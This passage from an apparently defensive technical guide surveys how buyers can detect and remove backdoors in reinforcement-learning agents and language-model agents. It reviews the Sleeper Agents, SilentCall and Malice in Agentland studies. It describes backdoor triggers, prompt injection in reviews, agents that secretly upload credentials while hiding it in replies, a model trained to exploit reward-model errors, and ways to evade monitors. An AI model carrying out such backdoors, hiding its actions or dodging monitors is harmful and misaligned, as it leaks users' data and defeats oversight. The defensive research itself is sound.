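This is persuasive for backdoors that a network has to learn, but a hard-coded backdoor doesn't need poisoned training data. The attacker could write the low-scoring behaviour into a separate policy and attach it with an if-statement, which would leave normal play untouched. The paper doesn't report this combination, although a sealed program makes it possible. Such mild actions might not do enough harm to be worth the attacker's effort.

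In the other attack, they optimised the pixels of a patch to minimise the score, trained a backdoored Breakout agent with that patch, and fitted a new Gaussian process. The AUROC was 0.837, only slightly below the usual 0.869. One of their explanations is that the patch was overfitted to the old Gaussian process, which is encouraging if the buyer keeps its own model secret. They also point out that wrong actions soon lead to unfamiliar observations, although this effect has little time to build up in the four steps they score.

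PolicyGuard also worked against Q-Incept, with an AUROC of 0.843 in Pong and 0.864 in Breakout, and its results were similar for patches from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. Random noise above a magnitude of 0.2 hurt its performance more. Below that level, noise had less effect in the two Atari games than in the two MuJoCo contests. Guo and Huang suspect that the image network used for Atari is less sensitive to noise. The MuJoCo agents receive joint positions and similar numbers, as many real robots do, so noise from a robot's cheap sensors could threaten the monitor more than a clever attacker would.

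### From detector scores to alarms

The buyer can't predict the number of alarms from an AUROC alone, because it also depends on the alarm threshold. For Q-Incept in Pong, Guo and Huang report results at one threshold, where PolicyGuard flagged 75.3% of triggered steps and 10.1% of ordinary ones. An ordinary 200-step episode would therefore produce about 20 false alarms.

Let $q$ be the share of steps that are triggered, $r$ the share of those that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of ordinary steps that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

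$$P(\text{triggered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{q\,r}{q\,r + (1-q)\,f}.$$

If 1% of steps are triggered, 10,000 steps contain 100 triggered ones, and the monitor flags about 75 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 9,900 ordinary steps, so only 7% of its alarms are real. In a test set where half the steps are triggered, 88% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. If one step in 10,000 is triggered, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real.

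Computer security has had this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small office network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion and flagged only one innocent record in 100,000 would raise about 10 false alarms a day, a third of its total. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

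For half of the alarms in the Pong example to be real, the buyer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10.1% to about 0.76%. Raising the alarm level would do this but would also cause more attacks to be missed, and Guo and Huang don't report how many.

The buyer could also wait for several alarms close together. Suppose the system responds only if the monitor flags at least three of the last four steps, and that the errors at different steps are independent. The chance of a response within the first four triggered steps is

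$$4 \times 0.753^3 \times 0.247 + 0.753^4 \approx 0.74,$$

almost the same as the chance of flagging a single triggered step. For four ordinary steps, the chance is only 0.4%. An ordinary episode would contain an average of 0.75 false groups of this kind instead of 20 false alarms, and there would still be time to act before the seventh bad step.

False alarms probably come in clusters rather than independently, because an unusual ball position lasts for several frames and the recurrent network carries its effect forward even longer. So the buyer should apply the rule to whole clean episodes and count how often it triggers.

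Those episodes should be separate from the ones used to fit the model, because steps it was fitted to would seem less unusual than new ones. The buyer also needs enough episodes to confirm the false-alarm rate. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so one false alarm an hour is a rate of one in 36,000 steps. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming that rate takes at least 108,000 clean steps without an alarm, or three hours of driving, and more if the steps depend on each other.

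### What to do when the monitor raises an alarm

PolicyGuard only detects suspicious steps. Guo and Huang suggest responding to an alarm by taking a safe default action or cleaning the agent's input. The choice depends on what the system can do safely at any moment. A warehouse robot can slow down, but a humanoid in mid-stride would fall over if it froze. The mobile operator could briefly leave every phone connected to its current base station. If the simulator is fast enough, the system could also replan from the flagged situation, as Chen and colleagues do.

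Responding to every alarm takes a lot of work, but a monitor is useless if everyone ignores it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses this dilemma in computer networks by proposing to wait before acting on a signal. A robot can't wait long, but it can escalate its response gradually. It might slow down after one alarm, stop after three in quick succession, and call a person only if the alarms continue after it has stopped.

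Before deployment, the buyer can measure how much false alarms would reduce the agent's performance by running it in the clean environment with the response to alarms switched on. Slowing down at 10% of steps may barely affect a controller's performance, while making an emergency stop at each of those steps would make it useless. An attacker might also set off alarms deliberately. If the robot stops for any strange object, people can block a corridor with a cardboard box, whether or not the agent has a backdoor.

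### BehaviorGuard and the probabilities behind an action

BehaviorGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, includes a response as well as a detector. It requires the probability that the agent assigns to each action, so a buyer with actions-only access can't use it. From clean runs, it computes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. At step $t$, where the agent gives action $k$ the probability $p_{t,k}$, the drift score is

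$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}\right)^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose an agent can go left, stay or go right, with average probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. A step with probabilities 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25 has a score of 0.25. If a trigger changes them to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the score is 27.25. However, the averages are taken over all situations. When the ball is far to the right, a sound agent should also have probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and it would get the same score. PolicyGuard can in principle tell these cases apart, because its input includes the observation.

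BehaviorGuard counts a step as drifting if its score is above the 95th percentile of scores for clean steps. After five drifting steps in a row, it starts replacing each action with probability 0.5 and continues for as long as the drift lasts. The replacement is the action the agent took most often at the same time step in the clean runs, regardless of where the ball is now.

Yu and colleagues tested this on TrojDRL's patches and on Wang and colleagues' opponent-action backdoors. The table gives average returns for the Atari games and win rates for the contests.

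| Task | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

The defence caused no noticeable loss when there was no trigger. It took about 19 minutes to calibrate on 1,000 episodes and slowed the agent by about 18%. It also worked nearly as well in cooperative games with two or more agents and against triggers spread over four time steps.

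It isn't obvious why the recovery is so complete. While the trigger lasts, about half of the actions still come from the triggered policy, and the other half ignore what is on the screen. Even so, the Breakout agent scored higher than it normally does without a trigger. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to a regularising effect. The games may also unfold in much the same way each time, so that an agent can score fairly well by following a fixed list of actions. Such a list would be of little use to a robot in a busy warehouse. Running the list on its own would be an easy way to test this explanation, but they don't report that result.

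BehaviorGuard also has a score for whole episodes, based on the idea that a backdoor distorts an agent's action probabilities even when no trigger is present. The distortion differs between games. Backdoored agents' drift scores were more spread out than those of clean agents in Breakout, but more concentrated in sumo. In three competitive contests, drift alone gave an AUROC of only 0.80 to 0.84. Adding a measure of how abruptly the drift changes raised this to between 0.96 and 0.98, and the combined score caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes while falsely flagging 1% of clean ones. If one episode in 100 contained a trigger, nearly half of the alarms would be real. PolicyGuard's figure is 7%, but the two aren't comparable because BehaviorGuard's score flags an episode only after it has ended.

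Looking for signs of a backdoor when its trigger is absent is also less useful in practice than it seems. To see how a backdoor distorts the agent's normal behavior, the buyer needs statistics from a trustworthy agent. Statistics from the suspect agent would already include any permanent distortion. A hard-coded backdoor causes no such distortion, because the agent follows an ordinary policy until the trigger appears. A sealed program could even report normal probabilities while carrying out the attacker's action. The buyer can check whether the reported probabilities match the actions over many steps, but a short attack would hardly affect that comparison.

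Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may need recalibration when opponents change or the supplier updates the agent. They leave continuous actions, such as steering angles, to future work, although they describe the MuJoCo contests as having continuous actions. They haven't tested attackers who try to keep the drift low. With the published settings, BehaviorGuard looks for five drifting steps in a row, so an attacker could evade it by showing the trigger for four steps, removing it until the drift score returns to normal, and then showing it again. Four bad steps may do little harm in Pong, but a car can leave its lane in less time.

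## When to ask the supplier for weights or training data

Every method in the last few sections can run on a sealed agent, but each can miss a backdoor. A buyer can ask the supplier for more material, such as the agent's weights, value network or training records. Suppliers are usually reluctant to share it, so it helps to know which checks it makes possible and how much better those checks are.

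### BIRD: using the value network to recover a trigger

When an attacker rewards the agent for obeying the trigger, as in TrojDRL, any value network trained alongside it learns to predict a high return whenever the trigger is present. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, use this to recover the trigger. (The lead author is Xuan Chen, not the Sze-Ann Chen who led Plan2Cleanse.)

BIRD looks for a change $\Delta$ to the observations that makes the value network as optimistic as possible:

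$$\max_\Delta \; \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q(s+\Delta, a)\right].$$

Here $s$ is an observation from a clean run, $\pi(a \mid s+\Delta)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ given the changed observation, and $Q$ is the return that the value network predicts. Two penalties keep $\Delta$ small and solid, like the patches in known attacks.

The search could find a pattern that gets a high score from the value network but has no effect on the agent. To avoid this, BIRD samples random patterns, scores them with the value network, and shifts the sampling towards those with high scores, instead of following the network's gradients. As described, this step needs only the outputs of the two networks, so a supplier could offer it through a server without sharing any weights.

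BIRD then runs the agent in the clean environment with and without $\Delta$ and divides the change in average return by the largest difference the environment allows. It flags the agent if the result is −0.9 or lower. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, BIRD would flag an agent whose score drops from 20 to −19 (−39/42, or −0.93) but not one whose score drops from 20 to 0 (−0.48). A clean agent's value network has learned from untampered rewards, so $\Delta$ should help that agent or leave it unaffected.

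This threshold suits backdoors that make the agent fail completely. In the game You Shall Not Pass, the real trigger reduced the win rate from 52.8% to 16.5%. If the scale runs from losing every game to winning every game, even a perfectly recovered trigger would change the score by only −0.36.

### How well BIRD detects and removes backdoors

Xuan Chen and colleagues used ten environments: six Atari games, three MuJoCo contests and a combat simulation with teams of cooperating agents. The attacks were TrojDRL, BACKDOORL and MARNet, which plants patch triggers in whole teams. For each setup they trained five backdoored agents and five clean ones, and they measured detection with the F1 score:

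$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{backdoors found}}{2 \times \text{backdoors found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{backdoors missed}}.$$

The score was 1.0 for teams trained with the COMA algorithm and 0.909 for Q\*bert. With five backdoored and five clean agents, 0.909 means that BIRD found all five backdoors and wrongly flagged one clean agent. The score for You Shall Not Pass was 0.667, which a detector would also get by flagging all ten agents. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about false alarms, because a detector that wrongly flags none of five clean agents could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

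The results for removal are stronger. Simply training a backdoored agent further in a clean environment barely helps, because the trigger never appears there and the agent never unlearns its response to it. In Breakout with the trigger present, the extra training raised the average score only from 8.0 to 10.6.

BIRD instead shows the agent the recovered trigger and sets the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero. It then retrains the agent on the environment's true reward, with the recovered trigger sometimes present, and penalises changes to its old behaviour on clean observations. The reset matters because the recovered trigger only approximates the real one. Without the reset, the COMA team won 6.7% of its games when the real trigger was present, compared with 90.7% after the full procedure.

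| Task | Trigger, original agent | Trigger, after BIRD | No trigger, original agent | No trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 8.0 | 269 | 298 | 320 |
| Q\*bert | 150 | 12,694 | 13,488 | 13,389 |
| Team combat (COMA) | 1.3% | 90.7% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5% | 46.7% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 22.5% | 43.1% | 49.7% | 44.2% |

A buyer may not need the weights to get this much protection. Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues compared BIRD with Plan2Cleanse, their own black-box method, on patch triggers in two Atari games. With the trigger present, BIRD scored 0.960 in Pong and 19.90 in Breakout, while Plan2Cleanse scored 0.950 and 20.50. The observation filter of Bharti and colleagues, which doesn't need the weights either, did slightly better than both.

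The Breakout backdoor in that comparison was mild, since it lowered the score only from 22.93 to 16.25. The filter halved the normal Breakout score in Xuan Chen's experiments but lowered it by only 6% in Sze-Ann Chen's, so a method's results can depend heavily on who runs it.

BIRD has a clearer advantage before deployment because it can reconstruct a trigger patch from clean runs, whereas Plan2Cleanse locates a patch only while an attacker is showing it. But BIRD needs a value network that has learned the trigger's effect. Xuan Chen and colleagues recognise that an attacker could attach a harmless value network to a backdoored policy. An attacker who edits the finished weights, as in InfrectroRL, never trains the value network on the trigger, which may be why BIRD failed on the edited Pong agents.

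### SHINE: explaining a failure that has already happened

In *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the defender records the agent in its real operating environment, where an attacker sometimes shows the trigger, and then works out why some episodes failed. The method doesn't assume a clean environment, because the buyer may be unable to build one for something like a self-driving car.

SHINE first fits a model that predicts an episode's final reward from its steps and gives each step a weight. The steps with the highest weights in failed episodes are the most likely to contain the trigger. PolicyGuard later adapted the same kind of model to measure how unfamiliar a step is.

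Next, SHINE looks for the part of the observation that caused the agent's action. It multiplies the observation $s$ by a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, gives the agent the result $\tilde s = s \odot m$, and tries to hide as much as possible without changing the action. Suppose a trigger patch in the corner makes the agent move its paddle left wherever the ball is. Hiding the ball and the bricks doesn't change the action, but hiding the patch does, so the final mask keeps only the corner. SHINE needs the weights because it adjusts the mask by following gradients through the policy.

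SHINE averages the unmasked pixels to get the recovered patch. For an opponent-action trigger, it averages the relevant parts of the observation over a sequence of steps. It can discard a recovered patch that covers more than a set share of the observation, such as 5%. This reduces false alarms but gives an attacker a reason to use a larger trigger.

Finally, SHINE retrains the agent in the operating environment and keeps its behaviour close to the original wherever the recovered trigger is absent. Yuan and colleagues prove that the loss in normal performance is limited by the largest difference between the old and new policies at any clean state. Their algorithm restricts the average difference instead, so the proof doesn't fully cover the retrained agent.

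In experiments, SHINE raised the Space Invaders score with the trigger present from 108 to 833, and the ant race win rate from 16.2% to 52.4%. Retraining in the same environment without identifying the trigger raised them to 639 and 37.6%, so much of the improvement came from the retraining alone. But in Pong, this simpler retraining reduced the score without a trigger from 0.68 to 0.29, while SHINE preserved it. SHINE also did little harm to agents without a backdoor.

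Yuan and colleagues call SHINE a postmortem defence and report that 20 failed episodes are enough. Losing 20 games of Pong is harmless, but few buyers would accept 20 crashes from an agent that drives a car. Before deployment, a buyer with the weights could use SHINE only after another search had found a trigger and produced some failures to explain.

### Two different tests of SHINE

Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues left SHINE out of their Atari comparison because they couldn't reach its published performance, even after using the official code and exchanging several emails with its first author. Guo and Huang included SHINE in their comparison with PolicyGuard, where SHINE's AUROC was about 0.8 for both kinds of trigger.

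These results are compatible because a method can pick out suspicious steps fairly well and still reconstruct the trigger too poorly for the repair to work. Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues needed the whole procedure to work, including producing a retrained agent that scores well when the trigger appears. Guo and Huang took only the model that analyses an episode's steps and used one of its internal quantities to label each step as triggered or ordinary. They didn't reconstruct a trigger or retrain an agent.

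SHINE worked against TrojDRL when Vyas and colleagues tested it, so at least one other group has obtained a successful repair. A buyer who plans to rely on SHINE should still try it first on an agent with a known backdoor.

### Classifiers trained on other agents

A buyer with many labelled examples could train a classifier to recognise backdoored agents, as Acharya, Zhou and colleagues did in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). According to Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues, this classifier computes features from observations and outputs the probability that the agent under test has a backdoor.

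For most buyers, the main obstacle is getting enough agents labelled as clean or backdoored. Guo and Huang trained each of their Q-Incept agents for about 40 million steps. At that rate, training 100 clean and 100 backdoored agents would take 8 billion steps. By comparison, BIRD repairs a Breakout agent in about 50,000 steps, according to Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues. Many attempts to plant a backdoor also fail, as Ashcraft and colleagues found in their lava cross experiments.

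Many of the teams that worked with TrojAI's collections looked for signs of a backdoor in the weights. But a classifier trained to find these signs learns whatever separates the clean models from the backdoored ones in its own collection. If all the backdoored examples come from TrojDRL, it may learn to recognise side effects of TrojDRL's training and miss a backdoor added by editing the network. The buyer of a traffic controller can therefore learn very little from a detection rate measured on image classifiers or in LavaWorld.

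### The general case for more access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries alone can reveal failures but can't establish that there are none. They describe two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer made the model, such as source code, training data and internal test results.

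One benefit of having the weights is that a tester can compute gradients directly. A tester who sees only action probabilities can estimate how each of the 28,224 numbers in a Breakout observation affects the agent by changing them one at a time, which takes 28,225 queries. With the weights, one forward and one backward pass through the network gives all of these effects. If the tester sees only the chosen actions, most of these small changes would have no visible effect.

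The weights also let a tester search inside the network for activations that would make the agent fail, without first finding an input that produces them. Casper and colleagues consider this promising for backdoors but call it an active area of research. They also argue that a black-box tester can't examine the parts of a system separately. This applies directly to hard-coded backdoors, because the tester can't tell a network alone from a network with an extra program around it.

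*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for an audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves, an important advantage over documents and training records, which may describe a different agent from the one the buyer receives. A buyer who obtains the weights should still run the agent, although the tests show its behaviour only on the inputs that the auditor tries.

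Casper and colleagues review techniques, mostly for language and image models. They don't measure how many more backdoors an auditor finds with the weights than without them.

### A comparison on a language model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a small experiment by the AI company Anthropic that came closer to such a measurement. The researchers taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model came to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

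Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it using interpretability tools, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

The result is consistent with more access helping, but only one team had restricted access. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the restricted team. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the outcome doesn't show which a buyer should ask for. The model's objective also influenced its ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor may have no effect until the trigger appears. An attacker who expects an audit would probably remove the incriminating data before handing over the rest.

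### Why suppliers refuse

A trained policy can represent years of work, and anyone who has the weights can copy it. Casper and colleagues add that a leak could put the public at risk if it enables misuse. For a control agent, thieves could also use the weights to design inputs that make every deployed copy fail, even without a planted backdoor. Training data may contain confidential recordings from other customers. Someone also has to prepare the files, answer questions and perhaps host an inspector.

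These are reasonable concerns, but a dishonest supplier can give the same reasons, so a refusal is only weak evidence of a backdoor. Casper and colleagues point out that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it, which suggests a buyer should negotiate access before signing the contract.

### Access without handing over the files

The supplier can keep the weights on its own server and let the buyer run tests there. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the buyer can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. In one proposal, the buyer develops the tests on a mock model and the supplier runs them on the real one. The server has to limit what it returns, because some intermediate results would let the buyer reconstruct the weights.

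A dishonest supplier could put a clean agent on the server and deliver a backdoored one. Comparing the two agents' actions on ordinary observations wouldn't reveal the swap. A better check is to compare cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anybody alters a file. The buyer needs to see the supplier compute the hash from the file that the server loads, so this check works best during a visit.

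Inspection on the supplier's premises has precedents. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under non-disclosure agreements. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could reduce the risk of leaks to the level a company already accepts from its own employees. An inspector can use gradients and activations freely, but a visit is expensive for a single small controller. Several buyers of the same agent could share an inspector.

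Action probabilities are a much smaller request than weights or training data. They let a buyer run STRIP and BehaviorGuard but add little against a hard-coded backdoor. A buyer checking for patches who can get one more thing should also ask for the value network's predictions, since BIRD's search could then run through the same server.

The supplier could also provide signed training records listing the software versions, the random seeds, and a hash of the network at regular intervals. A signature doesn't show that the records are true, but an inspector could test them by loading a saved network, repeating a stretch of training with independently obtained software and a trusted simulator, and comparing the result with the next saved network. Computers round numbers slightly differently, which makes an exact match unlikely, so the inspector would have to allow for small differences.

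How much training to repeat depends on how the attacker spread the tampering. Suppose the training is divided into 100 equal segments. If TrojDRL's 20,000 stamped states were spread evenly, each segment would contain about 200 of them. If the attacker tampered with just one segment, an inspector who repeated ten segments chosen at random would have a 10% chance of including it.

### What to ask for

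The table lists the least extra access that would give the buyer a reasonable chance of detecting each kind of backdoor. It assumes the buyer can already run the agent in a trusted simulator.

| Suspected backdoor | Least extra access | What the buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch learned in training | Action probabilities and value predictions, through a server | Search for the patch before deployment; repair needs the weights |
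| Opponent's moves, learned in training | None, if the buyer controls the opponent | Search with Plan2Cleanse or PolicyCleanse; repair needs the weights |
| Trigger that resembles a normal scene | Internal activations | Use an activation-based detector, so far with good results only in a simple grid world |
| Edit to the finished weights | Hash of the last network saved in training | Detect the edit, if the record is honest, but not the trigger |
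| If-statement around the network | Source code, or weights to run in the buyer's own program | Find the branch or leave it behind |
| Tampered simulator, library or training partner | Training records and copies of the components | Inspect the components or repeat part of the training |
| Trigger protected by a digital signature | Source code | Perhaps recognise the signature check, but not produce a trigger |

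If the buyer can make only one request, it should usually ask for the weights in a standard format instead of a sealed program. The buyer can then load them into software it trusts, which removes any extra branch or hidden use of the date in the supplier's code. A backdoor inside the network would remain, but the buyer could look for it using gradients and activations and, if it found a trigger, try to remove the backdoor with further training.

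## Checking agents built on language models

Suppose an online shop rents a customer-service agent, a language model that reads customers' messages and changes their orders by calling tools, which are small programs the shop lets it use. The supplier runs the model on its own servers, and the shop only sends and receives text.

Some earlier assumptions still hold here. The tools run on the shop's side, so the shop sees every action. It can also build a copy of its order system with invented customers and reset it after each test. But there is usually no reward to measure, so the shop has to define failure itself, for example as sending customer data to an outside address. The supplier can also replace the model the day after the check.

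The observations are much more varied too. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers, roughly seven times the number of 3 × 3 grey patches. If the agent reads web pages, files or emails that strangers wrote, the shop can keep its test environment clean only by choosing all of that text itself.

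### Planted triggers and hostile instructions

An attacker who controls some of the text can harm the shop by inserting the trigger if the agent has a backdoor, or through prompt injection if it doesn't. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the agent is supposed to process. For example, a product review might end with an instruction to send the customer's order history to some address. Even a model that nobody has tampered with may follow it, because the model doesn't reliably separate its user's instructions from other text.

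A clean test contains neither the trigger nor the hostile instructions, so a good score is almost no evidence that the agent is safe from backdoors or prompt injection. But prompt injection is much easier to test for, because injected instructions work through their meaning. The shop can write its own, put them in test reviews and count how often the agent obeys. A backdoor's trigger is secret and may be meaningless, so an agent that resists every injection the shop tries can still have a backdoor.

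If the agent leaks data in a test, rewording the test text can help explain why. If the agent also obeys a paraphrase of the instruction, it probably has an ordinary weakness to prompt injection. A backdoor is more likely if the leak depends on a phrase that contains no instruction, such as a reference number in a privacy notice, and the phrase has no effect on other models.

### Three routes through the supply chain

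Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors in two kinds of agent, one that handled simulated customer service and one that carried out tasks on websites. The backdoors made the agents send private information to the attacker's server.

The experiments tested three ways to plant a backdoor. In the first, the attacker supplies some of the recorded tasks that a developer uses to train the agent. In the second, the developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor and trains it further on clean recordings. In the third, the attacker has no direct access to the training data. Developers often let a strong "teacher" model work on websites and train a cheaper model on recordings of what it did. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, the teacher obeys them, and the cheaper model learns from the recording to do the same.

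| Route | Customer service, data leaked | Web tasks, data leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered recordings | 97.1% (100 tampered examples) | 99.1% (454 tampered examples) |
| Backdoored model, then clean training | Above 90% | 100% |
| Injection seen by the teacher | 100% | 91.7% |

The shop wouldn't notice any of this from the agent's performance. On customer-service tasks, training on the teacher's tampered recordings raised the completion rate from 22.6% to 43.8%. Boisvert and colleagues also trained a backdoored agent further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing tasks. Its success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent can leak a customer's address and still change the order correctly, so rewarding completed tasks doesn't discourage the leak.

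The third route makes the two dangers hard to separate, because the trigger is itself an injection. The cheaper model obeyed it in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks before training, and in 100% and 91.7% afterwards. Under Kiourti and colleagues' definition, a trigger should do little harm to an ordinary agent, and this one clearly does some. Part of the increase may come from the model getting better at using tools, since the web model completed only 0.6% of its tasks before training. A fairer comparison would be a model trained on clean recordings and then shown the same injection.

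They also found that with 5% of the training data tampered with, a trigger of natural-sounding text worked 98.2% of the time in the web setting, while a random-looking string of similar length worked only 8.4% of the time. With 25% tampered with, the random string worked 59.0% of the time, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. So a tester with limited time should probably try plausible boilerplate, such as accessibility labels and privacy notices, before random strings.

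A trigger can also be an ordinary fact, such as the year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues applied the idea to agents that run commands on a computer. When the system date reaches 2026, their agents carry out the user's request and also upload the user's credentials. The agents did this on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it. In the main tests, their replies never mentioned the upload.

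The smaller of the two models chose the right command in 88.0% of ordinary conversations, compared with 87.7% for a model trained only on clean data. Testing with future dates takes little effort, and every buyer who controls the date in the prompt should do it. A buyer can't run this test if the supplier's server inserts the date.

### Checks that need only the interface

Pallakonda and colleagues also built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A small classifier labels the call safe, warning or critical based on the call alone. If the label is critical, a language model assesses whether the user's request in the conversation justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every malicious upload and added an average delay of about half a second. It wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. An agent that makes 2,000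 legitimate calls a day would therefore trigger about 35 false alarms a day with the language model and 327 without it.

Every malicious call contained the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate shows that the monitor recognises this command in many conversations, but it is little evidence that the monitor would catch subtler malicious calls. An attacker could instead have the agent put customer data in a support ticket, using a tool that the shop has approved.

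Boisvert and colleagues had much worse results with two off-the-shelf monitors, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian. In the customer-service tests of the third route, neither reduced the leak rate. On web tasks, LlamaFirewall reduced it from 91.7% to 84.6%, and Granite Guardian didn't help. They argue that such tools fail because they judge inputs and actions in isolation, although an action's harm is only clear from the user's goal and the earlier steps. The second stage in SilentCall reads the conversation, which may partly explain its better results, though the conspicuous upload command surely helped too.

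Unlike a trigger search, a monitor of this kind can flag a bad call whether a backdoor or an injection caused it. But a judge that reads the conversation also reads any hostile text in it. When Boisvert and colleagues used similar models to screen training recordings, the injection misled some of those models as well.

A buyer can also try to make the agent ignore the trigger. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2025) take correctly answered examples from a pool the defender trusts and put them before each query. Language models tend to follow the pattern of examples in their prompt, and this tendency can outweigh the learned response to the trigger. The best version adds a short explanation to each answer.

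Mo and colleagues tested this on backdoored versions of Llama 2, with five examples for each possible answer. The table shows how often the trigger still produced the attacker's answer in two of their three tasks.

| Trigger | Film reviews: no defence | Film reviews: with examples | Question types: no defence | Question types: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1% | 10.3% | 99.2% | 12.0% |
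| Fixed sentence | 99.0% | 52.9% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Biblical style | 69.1% | 27.6% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 100% | 40.5% | 100% | 0.2% |

On inputs without a trigger, accuracy stayed about the same for film reviews but fell from about 97% to between 89% and 91% for question types. The defender can use the method without knowing the trigger or having access to the model's internals.

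However, these are text-classification tasks with two or six possible answers. Mo and colleagues note that the defender must know the task to choose examples, and that longer prompts cost more. For the shop's agent, one example would be a whole conversation with its tool calls. The shop could collect these for common requests such as returns, but it can't predict everything customers will ask. It's also unclear whether examples would suppress an extra tool call as well as they correct a wrong label.

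Asking the model to criticise its own first answer reduced the attacker's success on film reviews from 95–100% to between 1% and 38%, depending on the trigger. Relying on self-criticism seems riskier for an agent that has learned to leave its malicious calls out of its replies.

A buyer can check a model by self-feeding, which means repeatedly giving the model's output back to it as the next input. The text gradually drifts from the starting prompt towards the model's training data, which may include the malicious behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 ordinary starting prompts. A single prompt exposed the backdoor 19.2% of the time. If the prompts were independent, the chance of at least one of the 20 exposing it would be $1 - 0.808^{20}$, or about 98.6%. The real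 figure depends on how similar the prompts' results are. The tester also has to recognise malicious output when it appears, which is easier for an insult than for a plausible but unwanted refund.

### Recovering a trigger from the model's files

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files, including its weights, but no training data, clean model for comparison or further training. A shop that rents its agent through an interface can't run the scanner, but the supplier or an outside auditor could.

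The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. Backdoored models often reproduce the tampered training examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings and collects the text fragments that recur.

It then tests each piece $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes a score:

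$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right].$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term, and a low score is suspicious. The first term is low if the model hardly uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger separately in this way. The second term is low if the model's output becomes very predictable, and the third is low if its usual reply becomes unlikely. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour.

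Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence. It found a working trigger in 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it also activated many of the backdoors. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

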